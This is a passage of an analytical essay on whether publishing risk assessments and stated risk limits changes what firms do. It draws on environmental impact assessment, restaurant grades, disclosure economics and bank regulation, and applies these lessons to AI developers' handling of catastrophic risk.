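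*The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a post on the blog Eight to Late, sets out Power's argument. A company doesn't have a single risk appetite, because different groups inside it see the same risk differently. A sales team and an audit team, for example, will usually want different limits. The controls also come from accounting, so they produce detailed procedures and long document trails. Staff work hard on these and feel that they are dealing with risk, but Power calls this a "cognitively comfortable world". Imagining what else could go wrong is uncomfortable, and the checklists leave little time for it. Finally, each company looks at its own controls and can miss the connections between companies, through which one company's failure may spread to others.

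Power proposes treating risk appetite as the result of a continuing argument among people with different values. He suggests learning from business continuity management, the work of keeping an organisation running through a disaster, because it brings together specialists from different fields.

Power raises a serious objection to the idea that a company only needs to publish a number. A board could adopt a limit of 1 in 100,000, document its compliance, and never discuss the disaster that happens. But his remedy, continued argument over the company's risk appetite, also has weaknesses. An outsider can't easily tell a real argument from a staged one, and a company that keeps renegotiating its appetite can talk itself into accepting almost any risk. Power doesn't reject numerical measures, and the two approaches work better together because argument helps people find dangers and a fixed limit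 makes it harder to explain them away.

His essay also argues why risk management failed without measuring how often it does. Later work gives the argument some support. Power, Ashby and Palermo note in *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations* that many official reports and commentaries on the crisis found that financial firms had formal frameworks and skilled modellers but poorly understood the social side of risk-taking.

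### When an assessment does change a project

The Supreme Court did consider the procedures required for environmental studies "almost certain" to affect an agency's decision, because officials have to look at the harm before they commit resources, and because critics and other public bodies can respond to a draft.

Evidence from Denmark, which introduced environmental impact assessment into its planning system in 1989, partly supports this. In about half of the cases researchers later studied, the project changed before the developer formally applied for permission. In more than 90%, it changed during the formal assessment, although most of those changes were minor.

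Changes a firm makes while preparing a risk assessment are easy to miss in the published version. Suppose a farmer planning a large pig unit beside a stream discovers, while preparing the application, that manure would run into the water, and moves the buildings 300 metres away. The published study then shows no serious harm to the stream, and the authority approves the plan. Someone who read only the study might conclude that the farmer had assessed the risk and carried on as before. An AI developer that removed dangerous material from a model's training data after an early test could give the same impression.

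The Danish figures are limited too, because they count changes without measuring how much harm each one prevented. Ninety small improvements could matter less than one cancelled project. The Danish researchers also found that people considered a shrinking range of environmental effects as the process went on. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, analysed studies of what environmental assessment achieves and concluded that it plays a limited role in decisions about design and consent, mainly because of its "passive integration" with those decisions. Both findings can be true if assessments often change the details of a project but seldom decide whether it goes ahead.

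Timing seems to explain much of the difference between the Danish projects and the Nimrod. Moving a pig unit costs very little before it is built, but by 2001 the ministry was using a fleet of ageing aircraft in several wars. *EIA screening in Denmark* (Nielsen, Christensen and Kørnøv, 2005) found that even screening, the early step in which an authority decides whether a project needs a full assessment, is in effect a form of regulation and can be cost-effective. This is probably because developers improve their plans to avoid the full assessment.

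A developer also has more reason to make changes if someone else can refuse permission. In Denmark, the authority that decides on a project also writes the assessment, whereas in many other countries the developer writes it. *Theorising EIA effectiveness*, which draws on a national survey and interviews with experts, suggests that this may make assessment more effective when it fits the authority's own interests. That condition is important because the Forest Service also wrote its own study, and it had already rated Sandy Butte the best site in the state for a major downhill resort in 1970.

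It also helps if the people writing an assessment know how others really use what they are assessing. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but he recommended giving the people who fly and maintain aircraft a major role in writing them. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would start by looking for danger instead of assuming safety. His inquiry led the government to set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator, according to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body.

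This explanation of what makes assessments work is a reasonable guess, not an established result, because it comes from a handful of cases and some Danish research.

### A test for any published assessment

A reader can look for most of these faults by asking which result would have changed the decision, and who could have enforced that change.

Suppose an AI developer reports that its new model solved 62% of a set of hacking exercises, and concludes that it can safely release the model. If the report doesn't give the score at which the company would have held the model back, readers learn something about the model but not why the company judged it safe to release, since it might have reached the same conclusion at 95%. If the report gives a limit of 70%, readers can ask whether the company chose that figure before it saw the result, and whether the model could realistically have reached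 it, since a company could easily set a limit that no current model will reach.

Suppose the model had scored 75%. If only the chief executive could have stopped the release, and the chief executive wanted it, the limit only stated what the company intended to do. A safety officer with a veto would be better, provided the chief executive can't dismiss the officer for using it. A regulator or court that could block the release would be better still. It also matters whether whoever could block the release would have seen the full results or only a summary by the team that built the model. QinetiQ could have refused to sign off the Nimrod safety case, but that power was little use because it hadn't read the reports.

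The test can be unfair to a company that dealt with the danger early, because its final result will look harmless. The company can fix this by also publishing what it changed during development. For example, it could report, "An early version scored 81%, so we delayed release for two months and retrained it," which shows that a result changed its decision.

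## How could publishing an assessment change what a firm does?

A company may find it harder to ignore its own risk assessment once other people have read it. Governments often count on this effect. Since 1997, Los Angeles County has required restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. The county relies on diners to reward an A and doesn't order any restaurant to get one. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) reports that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

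Researchers use the term "targeted transparency" for when a government makes organisations publish specific facts, hoping that readers' reactions will push the organisations to behave better.

### From publication to response

Fung and colleagues describe a six-step cycle. A rule requires disclosure, new information comes out, people notice and understand it, they act on it, the organisation notices their actions, and it responds. If any step fails, the later ones probably won't happen.

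The cycle broke down in several places when American states tried to make hospitals disclose medical errors. In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine reported that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and some hospitals were ten times safer than others. But often only an expert can tell an error from an unavoidable complication, and some records stayed in county courthouses. Most patients ignored hospital report cards and asked their doctors, relatives and friends instead. Many had little choice of hospital because of where they lived or what their insurance covered.

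Fung and colleagues conclude that people use new information when it helps them get something they want, reaches them as they are making a decision, and is easy to understand. A grade in a restaurant window does all three. Even then, people may use the information for a purpose other than the intended one. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of nutrition labels, which the US government introduced to reduce heart disease and cancer. Many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they cut calories without cutting the saturated fat that mattered most for those diseases.

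Disclosure can also change what a firm does even if no outsider reads it. Hummel, in *Corporate Sustainability Reporting and the Cost of Green Compliance*, distinguishes a "transparency-action channel", in which outsiders pressure the firm, from an "internal-information channel", in which the firm learns about itself while preparing the report. Hummel says that accounting research has found real effects (changes in what firms do) but offers limited evidence on which steps in the process produced them.

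### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company runs a plant with a 2% chance each year of a serious accident. A safeguard costing $10 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. An accident would cost society $5 billion, of which the company would bear $500 million.

The safeguard would save the company 1% of $500 million, or $5 million a year. That is half of what the safeguard costs, so the company doesn't buy it. Society as a whole would gain 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million a year, which is five times the cost.

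Suppose the company has to publish its 2% estimate. Publication changes its choice only if staying at 2% would then cost it, in expectation, over $5 million a year more than moving to 1%. If any mention of accidents drives away $20 million of business, the company loses that amount whether it publishes 1% or 2%, so it still has no reason to buy the safeguard.

### Who could make the difference?

Companies watch investors more closely than any other readers. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains that disclosure makes share prices more accurate, which helps takeover bidders spot badly run firms. But an investor who cares only about returns would agree with the managers in the example, because spending $10 million to save $5 million loses money. Disclosure to investors works better when managers are wasting shareholders' money, for instance by neglecting a safeguard that costs $3 million and saves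 $5 million.

Some investors also own shares in other companies that the accident would damage. Suppose $1 billion of the damage would fall on companies with the same shareholders. The safeguard would then save those shareholders $15 million a year across all their holdings, so they should want the company to buy it. Other investors may simply not want to own a dangerous plant.

Customers can have a large effect if they care. After a series of deaths in rollover accidents, the US Congress passed a law in 2000 that required carmakers to give buyers facts about each model's rollover risk. According to *Governance by Transparency*, Congress hoped that buyers would choose safer cars and that manufacturers would respond. If the company in the example makes $300 million a year from its customers, losing 2% of that business because of the higher risk would cost it $6 million, just enough to make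 the safeguard worthwhile. But the plant's customers may care less than car buyers, who are protecting themselves and their families, because they may live hundreds of miles from the plant.

Employees are often closer to the danger, but they can't always act on what they learn. Fung and colleagues found that labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact, partly because workers had few other job options and little power to change conditions. Scarce, highly skilled staff are in a stronger position. If 600 engineers each wanted an extra $10,000 a year to work at a plant with the higher risk, it would cost the company $6 million a year.

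Rivals can learn from a published assessment. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that AI developers share safety information with governments, independent experts and one another, and that only developers who contribute should receive it. If a rival's report showed the company how to get the same protection for $4 million, the company would buy the safeguard without outside pressure, because it would save $5 million. Kolt and colleagues also expect the extra scrutiny to push less cautious developers to invest more in safety. But publication could also make firms less cautious. A manager who learns that every competitor runs a plant with a 3% risk may be satisfied with 2%.

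A regulator can skip most of the cycle by ordering the company to install the safeguard. It can also use published data in other decisions. American banks have to disclose their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood, and Fung and colleagues note that regulators can consider these figures when a bank asks permission for a merger. This gives a bank reason to worry about the figures even if it doesn't mind what its borrowers think of them. Kolt and colleagues point out that government bodies need technical expertise, legal authority and independence to make good use of safety reports from AI developers, and that governments will have to build much of this capacity.

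Courts might make the company pay for more of the harm. After an accident, the published assessment would help victims show that the company knew about the danger and turned down a safeguard worth far more than it cost. If the company expected to pay over $1 billion instead of $500 million, the safeguard would save it more than $10 million a year, so the company would buy it. But a company worth only $800 million could lose no more than that, so the safeguard would save it at most $8 million a year, and the threat of a lawsuit alone would not be enough to make it buy the safeguard.

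A company's managers may respond before the assessment is published. Fung and colleagues report that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their emissions were first made public, and that food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. These managers were guessing how customers and others would react. Managers might also discover while writing the report that nobody had ever worked out the chance of an accident. Writing it wouldn't change the decision in the example, where the managers already know the figures, but it could if they had assumed that an accident would cost the company $50 million and found that it would cost $2 billion.

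Early responses make disclosure hard to study, because a researcher who compares behaviour just before and just after publication will miss them.

Small pressures from different groups can add up. If customers, staff and courts each add $2 million to the cost of staying at 2%, the total is $6 million, and the company buys the safeguard although no single group could have persuaded it. If the safeguard cost $40 million, the same pressures wouldn't be enough to make the company buy it, even if society would still gain from it. ECGI's *What to expect from sustainability disclosures* (2025), a review of a lecture by the accounting professor Christian Leuz, concludes that even the best data can't force a change if economic incentives stay the same.

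### What should readers infer from silence?

Governments may not need to require disclosure. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, companies will voluntarily reveal the quality of their products because buyers assume the worst of any company that doesn't.

Suppose five companies have yearly accident risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Buyers know this range but not which company is which. If none of the companies publishes its risk, buyers assume that each has the average risk of 3%. The companies at 1% and 2% would look safer if they published, so they do. The average risk of the remaining three is now 4%, so the company at 3% publishes too. The last two average 4.5%, so the company at 4% also publishes. Buyers then know that the last silent company has a risk of 5%. Economists call this process unravelling.

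*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind this result. Companies must know their own quality and be able to prove it at no cost. Buyers must pay attention, know the range of quality on offer, be willing to pay for better quality, and draw the right conclusion from a company's silence. The paper also discusses many markets where the result fails. Restaurants with good hygiene scores, for example, generally didn't display them until the law required it.

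Sometimes disclosure would hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin suggest that this is why no cigarette manufacturer wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. Advertising a brand as less deadly would remind smokers that cigarettes kill people. An AI developer that announced a low risk of mass deaths from its products might have the same problem.

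Silence is also hard to interpret when a company may not know its own risk. If the example included five more companies that had not measured their risk, they would have nothing to publish. If their risk averaged 3% and the companies at 4% and 5% also stayed silent, the average for the seven silent companies would be about 3.4%. The company at 4% would look worse if it published, so it would stay silent and unravelling would stop.

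None of the twelve AI companies in SaferAI's study stated a full risk tolerance. A reader can't conclude from this that all twelve would accept terrible risks, since some have probably never chosen a limit. If one company published a strict limit, silence from the others would start to look worse, but only if readers believed that the company would keep to it.

A law that requires some companies to disclose information can lead others to disclose less. Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2021), in *When you talk, I remain silent*, found that companies outside a disclosure rule cut back their voluntary disclosures when similar companies had to publish, because readers could already learn something about them from the published information. If this happens in AI, a law that covered only the largest developers might leave the public knowing less about the smaller ones.

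### How disclosure can backfire

A company may avoid looking for risks so that it has no bad news to publish. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses a model in which companies decide whether to pay for information about the dangers of their products. In this model, companies gather less information when they have to publish whatever they learn.

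Suppose a hypothetical test costs $1 million and is equally likely to give a good or bad result. Publishing a good result would raise profits by $6 million, and publishing a bad one would lower them by the same amount. If the company can withhold a bad result, its profits fall by only $1 million, because a few customers become suspicious. The test is then worth $2.5 million on average before its cost, so the company runs it. If the company must publish the result either way, the average gain is zero, so it doesn't run the test.

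A duty to publish test results works best with a duty to test. But Polinsky and Shavell note that regulators rarely know enough to specify every useful test. American mattress makers, for example, had to test whether a mattress resisted a flame for 30 minutes, but not how poisonous its smoke was. Similarly, a law could require an AI developer to test its models for known dangers, such as help with making pathogens, but the developer could still avoid looking for new ones.

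A company may still want to run the test, even if it has to publish the result, because the test could reveal a fault before it causes an expensive accident. That incentive is weak when most of the harm would fall on other people.

A company that does measure its risk can lower the reported figure without reducing the danger. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that report cards led hospitals and doctors to avoid the sickest patients, who would have raised their death rates. According to Fung and colleagues, some American manufacturers reduced their reported pollution by changing definitions or estimation methods, and some may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were possibly more toxic, though total releases of the listed chemicals still fell. In the worked example, the company could pay consultants $1 million to find assumptions that bring its estimate down from 2% to 1%. If readers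 believed the new estimate, the company would escape all the outside pressure for a tenth of the price of the safeguard.

Boilerplate is even easier to produce. If a rule requires companies to describe their risks but doesn't specify how, the owner of the plant can write that "accidents could adversely affect our operations". Readers couldn't tell from this whether the company had bought the safeguard, so they couldn't reward it for doing so.

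Disclosure may also change how people feel about their own conduct. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive. Cain and colleagues suggest that these advisers felt free to mislead because they had given fair warning, and that they also raised their estimates to offset the discount they expected listeners to apply. Listeners did discount the advice, but by too little, so disclosure left them worse off.

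Later experiments had more mixed results. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could make advice more or less biased, depending on whether people thought the norm was to put clients or themselves first. Sah also found that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the favourable results because they think disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

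Evidence from medicine is also mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews research on laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. The 2012 federal law had little effect on the average payment, but companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors.

An AI developer that publishes a frank warning might similarly feel freer to take the risk, since nobody can say it hid the danger. But that is a guess, because the experiments tested individuals giving advice to someone who could discount it. A company's decision to release a model involves many people, and the strangers put at risk by the release can't protect themselves by discounting what the company says.

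### Do these conditions hold for catastrophic AI risk?

Restaurant hygiene is unusually well suited to disclosure because inspectors can see problems such as rodent droppings, the diner is the person who would get sick, and there is usually another restaurant nearby. Catastrophic AI risk differs on nearly all of these points.

The harm is too rare for anyone to correct a false estimate from experience. Dranove and Jin observe that even hospital deaths are often too infrequent for reliable comparisons between hospitals. As with the Nimrod, years without an accident are weak evidence that the risk is low. In the worked example, a plant with a 1% yearly risk has a 61% chance of running for fifty years without an accident, and a plant with a 2% risk still has a 36% chance. AI developers replace their models far more often than every fifty years, and the risk limits they hope to stay within are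 much lower than 1%.

Outsiders can't easily check a developer's claims either. Grossman, Milgrom, and Polinsky and Shavell all assume in their models that a company can prove what it says. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a company could do this by publishing its test results and having a reputable independent body vouch for them. A reviewer could confirm that an AI developer ran certain tests and that a safeguard blocked certain attacks, but not that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000.

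Reviewers have their own incentives. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds, and Dranove and Jin describe how shopping around for a rating can bias the ratings that get published, even if every agency is honest. An AI developer that picks its own reviewer creates a similar conflict, particularly if it can decide whether to publish the review. An independent body could choose the reviewer instead.

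Customers have little reason to act on the information, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Even a customer who worries about pandemics knows that cancelling one subscription will hardly change the risk. Fung and colleagues say that a manufacturer might cut pollution to protect its reputation, but not to stop nearby residents from moving away, since their departure is unlikely to affect its profits. Most people who would die in an AI catastrophe have even less influence over the developer than those residents have over the manufacturer.

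Investors and courts have the weaknesses already described, and both get worse as the harm grows.

The remaining audiences are staff, rivals, regulators and the developer's own managers. Skilled AI researchers can understand a risk report and can often work elsewhere, so they may be an important audience, though some will care more about pay or interesting work. Rivals can copy a good safeguard. Regulators have the most direct power, provided the law lets them use it and the report reaches them in time. Fung and colleagues stress that people need information when they are making a decision. If a developer publishes a system card on the day it releases a model, a regulator who reads it can only try to limit or reverse the release.

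A stated limit would make an assessment easier to use, much as a letter grade does, because employees and journalists could spot a breach without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. But it would also give the company more reason to adjust its assumptions until the estimate falls within the limit, so the limit would be much less useful unless someone could see the calculations and challenge them.

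## Has disclosure changed how much risk banks and listed companies take?

Unlike most AI developers, banks have written limits on risk and supervisors who can see and challenge the calculations behind a risk estimate. Listed companies in the United States have also had to publish their main risks every year since 2005. If disclosure makes firms take less risk, the effect should show up in banks and listed companies.

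The effect of disclosure on risk-taking is hard to measure even for banks and listed companies, mainly because a disclosure rule usually applies to everyone at once. If listed companies start publishing their risks in 2005 and take fewer risks in 2008, the cause may be the rule or the financial crisis. To separate the two, researchers need to compare these companies with similar ones that the rule didn't cover. Leuz and Wysocki (2016), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, reviewed a large body of research and concluded that evidence on what these rules cause was still relatively rare, and that evidence on real effects was lacking. They also found little evidence on externalities, even though effects on outsiders are central to the economic case for regulation.

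Newer studies do find some changes in conduct, though not always changes that a regulator would want.

### Risk factors in American annual reports

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added a "risk factors" section to the annual report in 2005. Companies have wide discretion over the wording and do not have to say how much risk they would accept.

The Investor Responsibility Research Center Institute analysed the risk factor disclosures of 50 large companies and found them typically vague, repetitive and "boilerplate", according to Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape*. Academic studies have tended to be more favourable, finding that companies that face more risk list more risk factors and that companies write most about the kinds of risk they face. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang note that regulators and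 academics disagree about the value of these disclosures, and that most of the academic evidence predates the financial crisis.

Both sides could be right, because a vague section can still be informative when it changes. An investor learns almost nothing from "We depend on a small number of suppliers" if the company writes it every year, but might wonder what has happened to the suppliers if the sentence is new this year. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* (2022) found that changes in individual risk factors helped predict how much a company's share price would later move, and were more informative than crude measures such as word counts. Companies must also update the section during the year if their risks change materially. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that did so had lower share returns around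 the filing date than companies that did not.

These effects are on share prices, which can fall without managers doing anything differently. The rule did change what managers wrote. American law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over their forecasts if they include meaningful warnings, so companies that expected to be sued already had a reason to publish risks. According to *Shift from Voluntary to Mandatory Disclosure of Risk Factors* (2014), the disclosures of companies at low risk of lawsuits became more like those of high-risk companies after 2005, although the high-risk companies still disclosed more.

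Researchers at HKUST found in *How Cautionary Language Help Companies Avoid Lawsuits and Encourage Information* (2022) that companies publishing risk factors for the first time became more willing to make statements about the future, particularly optimistic ones. The same legal protection probably explains this, because the new warnings made it legally safer to be optimistic. Investors may have benefited from the extra information, but saying more about its prospects doesn't make a company less risky.

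In *Do Mandated Risk Disclosures Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?*, Yoon (2023) found that the 2005 rule reduced risk-taking at companies whose managers had underestimated how much results might vary, and at companies where shareholders and lenders had conflicting interests.

Suppose a company owes its lenders $80 million. If it plays safe, it will be worth $100 million, leaving $20 million for its shareholders. It could instead take a gamble that is equally likely to leave it worth $150 million or $30 million. The company would then be worth only $90 million on average, but shareholders would get $70 million if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails, or $35 million on average. They would therefore prefer the gamble, even though it would cut the lenders' average payment from $80 million to $55 million. Lenders who learn about the gamble in time can charge more interest or refuse to lend,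 which gives shareholders a reason to play safe.

Yoon studied some of the changes in detail at American power plants. After the rule, plants with these conflicts or with inaccurate forecasts kept more fuel in stock, found more suppliers and spread their operations over a wider area. These are the practical precautions one would hope a risk assessment would prompt. Managers of the plants with inaccurate forecasts seem to have learned something from having to describe their own risks.

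Au and Tan (2025), in *Does Mandatory Risk Disclosure Harm Corporate Innovation?*, also found that companies became more cautious, but they regard this as a cost. They studied 5,202 American companies that had reported research spending or at least one patent between 1994 and 2010, and compared the years before and after the 2005 rule. They also used the SEC's 2008 exemption for small companies, comparing companies with less than $50 million in revenue with those that had between $50 million and $100 million.

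| Measure | Average change after the 2005 rule | Effect of the 2008 exemption on small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on research and development | $1.294 million lower | 1.644% higher |
| Patents | 0.371 fewer | 0.137% more |
| Citations per patent | 0.654 fewer | 0.185% more |
| Market value per patent | $1.929 million lower | 0.249% higher |

Companies also shifted from novel patents towards ones that built on existing technology, and spent more on physical assets such as buildings and equipment. Au and Tan think the rule made it harder or more expensive to raise money for research, because innovation fell much more at companies without cash of their own. It is easier for a company to describe how a new drug might fail than to put a value on the chance of curing cancer, so a rule that covers only risks may make investors too pessimistic.

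The financial crisis falls in the middle of the later period, so its effects are hard to separate from those of disclosure in the before-and-after figures. Comparing companies on either side of the exemption line avoids that problem, but the effects it finds are small, taken at face value. A company that filed ten patents a year would need about 73 years to file one extra patent. Au and Tan's line may also misclassify some companies as exempt or non-exempt, because the SEC classed most companies by whether the public held less than $75 million of their shares. It used the $50 million revenue test only when it couldn't determine that amount.

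The two studies are reasonably consistent. Companies probably took somewhat less risk, and whether that was good depends on which risks they gave up. Storing extra fuel at a power plant protects customers as well as investors, but when a drug company drops an early cancer treatment, it protects its investors at the expense of patients.

There is also some evidence from climate risk, where the harm to outsiders is much larger. The SEC issued guidance in 2010 on how companies should report this risk. Companies that began reporting it became more active in protecting the environment and cut their carbon emissions, with larger changes at companies under pressure from climate-minded outsiders. These companies may have both disclosed climate risk and cut their emissions because they already expected stricter laws.

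### Stress tests, with and without publication

The Basel rules are international standards that require banks to hold enough capital to absorb losses and to publish information about their capital and main exposures. They also require supervisors to review each bank's risks. If a bank then makes fewer risky loans, disclosure may not be the reason, because the capital rules alone make those loans more expensive.

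The effect of disclosure is also hard to isolate in bank stress tests. A supervisor describes a bad scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, then estimates how much capital each bank would have left and compares it with a required minimum. In ordinary stress tests, supervisors publish each bank's result and can also require a weak bank to hold more capital. Durrani, Ponte Marques and colleagues (2022), in *Does the disclosure of stress test results affect market behaviour?*, found that publication gave markets new information, and that the share prices of banks with poor results fell on average and became more volatile. Other researchers have found that banks change their lending after stress tests, but a weak bank that cuts its risky loans may be reacting to its shareholders, its supervisor or both.

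Europe's recent climate stress tests help separate the two. Banks had to estimate how climate change, and policies against it, could damage their loans. A loan to a coal-fired power station, for example, might go bad if a carbon tax made the station unprofitable. Supervisors published only aggregate results and didn't impose extra capital requirements on banks that did badly. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, nonetheless hoped in 2019 that these tests would make possible a "virtuous circle" in which finance strengthened the effect of climate policy.

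Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco, in *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests*, studied individual loans around the time of the European Central Bank's 2022 climate stress test. Participating banks significantly cut their lending to industries that emit a lot of greenhouse gas, compared with banks that did not take part, and smaller borrowers suffered more. Individual banks' results were not published, so publication can't explain this. The banks may have learned something about their own loans, or expected the supervisor to impose capital requirements later.

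Bischof, Giese and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks*, found a more uneven response. They compared 55 European banks that took part in climate stress tests with 175 that did not, from 2017 to 2022. They checked each bank's reports for 35 kinds of climate information that the European Central Bank expects to see. The average tested bank added about 12 of these, an increase of 160% and about twice as many as the average untested bank.

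Only about half of the tested banks disclosed more than banks that had never taken the test. These banks tended to have more climate risk to begin with, to face questions about it from investors and analysts, or to have shown an earlier commitment, for instance by setting up a board committee on environmental and social issues.

Bischof and colleagues then followed more than 66,000 of the banks' corporate borrowers and found no overall difference in lending between tested and untested banks. A difference appeared only among the third of borrowers most exposed to the shift to a low-carbon economy. In this group, customers of tested banks that had greatly increased their disclosure ended up with fewer loans, especially long-term ones, and their sales and assets grew more slowly.

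The findings may not conflict with those of Gschossmann and colleagues, who looked at carbon-intensive industries, where a change is easiest to see. But the results for banks that disclosed more do not show that disclosure changed their lending. A bank whose directors had decided to take climate risk seriously would probably have published more about it and lent less to coal companies. The stress test may have given those directors the data they needed, and publication may have followed from a decision they had already made.

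Some of the risk also moved elsewhere. The committed banks shifted towards shorter loans, while tested banks that had not increased their disclosure shifted towards longer ones. Bischof and colleagues found signs that borrowers turned to less committed and less tightly regulated lenders. Anyone who read only the committed banks' reports would overestimate how much had changed.

### Publishing what supervisors find

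Sometimes the supervisor publishes the assessment. American bank regulators issue formal enforcement orders to banks they think are badly or dangerously run. Before 1989 they generally kept these orders private, but a law passed that year, after a wave of failures among savings institutions, made them public.

Kleymenova and Tomy (2021), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that the law led regulators to issue more orders, step in sooner, and rely more on publicly visible signs of trouble. The effects were stronger in counties where more people read newspapers. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* explains that the regulators were probably worried about their reputations. A regulator who acts too late on a failing bank may escape criticism if no one knows about the order, but a public order makes the delay harder to explain.

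Kleymenova and Tomy report in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility* that depositors also reacted, withdrawing money from a bank after it received a published order. Most of the money went to other banks in the same or neighbouring counties, and it came back in the years after regulators lifted the order. This gave banks a clear financial reason to avoid an order or, if they received one, to fix their problems.

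Publication also had drawbacks. The orders became more complex and contained more boilerplate, perhaps because regulators wrote them with outside readers in mind. Earlier intervention isn't always better, and Chicago Booth describes the effect on banks as mixed. Withdrawals could also bring down a weak bank that might otherwise have recovered.

### Internal limits and strong risk officers

A bank can set strict limits on its risks without disclosing them, so the effects of limits and of disclosure need separate evidence. In a large bank, hundreds of people can take risks with the bank's money, and executives may earn large bonuses if those risks pay off. Someone has to add up the exposures and have the authority to stop a profitable trading desk.

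Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at American bank holding companies. Companies that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and share returns, and less tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses) during it. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets later.

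This is encouraging for people who want AI companies to have independent safety officers, but the banks chose how strong to make their risk management. A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also refuse to buy complicated mortgage securities, which it would have refused even with a weak risk officer. Measuring the index before the losses rules out the possibility that the losses changed the banks' risk management, but not the possibility that the board's caution explains the result. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a later review, acknowledges that it is unclear why some banks have stronger risk management, and that the limited evidence points to how the bank is governed overall.

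This problem is smaller when a law forces banks to change their governance. The Dodd-Frank Act made larger American bank holding companies separate their risk committees from their audit committees. The quality of their financial reporting then improved compared with that of other banks, apparently because the audit committees had less to do and could concentrate on the accounts. This is better evidence that the separation caused the improvement, but better reporting does not show that the banks took less risk.

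None of this is evidence about publishing a risk appetite. Suppose a bank's board limits property loans to 20% of all lending, and a risk officer with real authority enforces the limit. The bank is safer even if its shareholders never see the limit. Publishing it could still help by making it embarrassing for the board to raise the limit to 30% during a property boom. To measure that benefit, researchers would need to compare banks with similar limits and similar risk officers, only some of which published their limits. A simple comparison between banks that publish and banks that don't would mostly reflect differences in how well the banks are run.

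A risk appetite statement is also only one part of the framework that the Financial Stability Board expects banks to have. If banks with good statements did better in the next crisis, it would be hard to say how much of the difference was due to the statements.

### Weak accounting controls

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Act requires managers to report each year whether their controls over financial reporting work. They must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that a serious error in the accounts will go unnoticed. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

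Unlike the risk-factor rule, this comes with a limit. Managers can't declare their controls effective if they have found even one material weakness.

The number of companies that fix a weakness after disclosing it is a poor measure of disclosure's effect. Companies would fix many of these problems anyway, because managers need reliable accounts to run the business and auditors would keep raising the issue in private. Some companies would also improve by chance. A firm might report a weakness in the year its finance director resigned, and none after it had hired a replacement. Comparing firms that report weaknesses with firms that do not is also unreliable, because the first group is likely to contain more firms that are growing fast, short of money or badly run.

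The Act also did more than require disclosure. It made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, added criminal penalties and created a body to oversee auditors. A company that became more cautious in 2004 might have been responding to any of these changes. Leuz and Wysocki treat the Act as a major extension of the whole disclosure regime, and their warning about causal evidence applies especially to it.

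Even a clear success here would show only that accounts had become more accurate. A company could have perfect controls over its financial reporting and still sell a very dangerous product.

### What carries over to AI

Lenders and depositors can protect themselves when they read bad news, unlike most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm. Studies that find companies acting more cautiously towards their lenders are therefore weak evidence of how they would act towards the public. A company might even reduce its investors' risk by dropping uncertain AI safety research and spending the money on products that already sell.

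Banks can also check their estimates fairly quickly. If a bank expects 2% of its 10,000 loans to fail this year and 3% do, either the estimate was too low or the economy got worse, and the supervisor will want to know which. With catastrophic AI risk there would be no losses to count, so a supervisor would have to challenge the reasoning behind the estimate.

Climate stress tests are the closest parallel to AI in this evidence, because the banks were estimating a fairly new kind of risk with little past data, and much of the harm would fall on other people far in the future. Gschossmann and colleagues' results suggest that requiring a firm to estimate its risk under supervision can change its decisions even if nobody publishes the estimate. Bischof and colleagues' results suggest that the firms most likely to respond are those that already care or are under pressure. A similar rule for AI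 might make careful developers more careful but have little effect on the rest, and some customers might move to the less careful ones.

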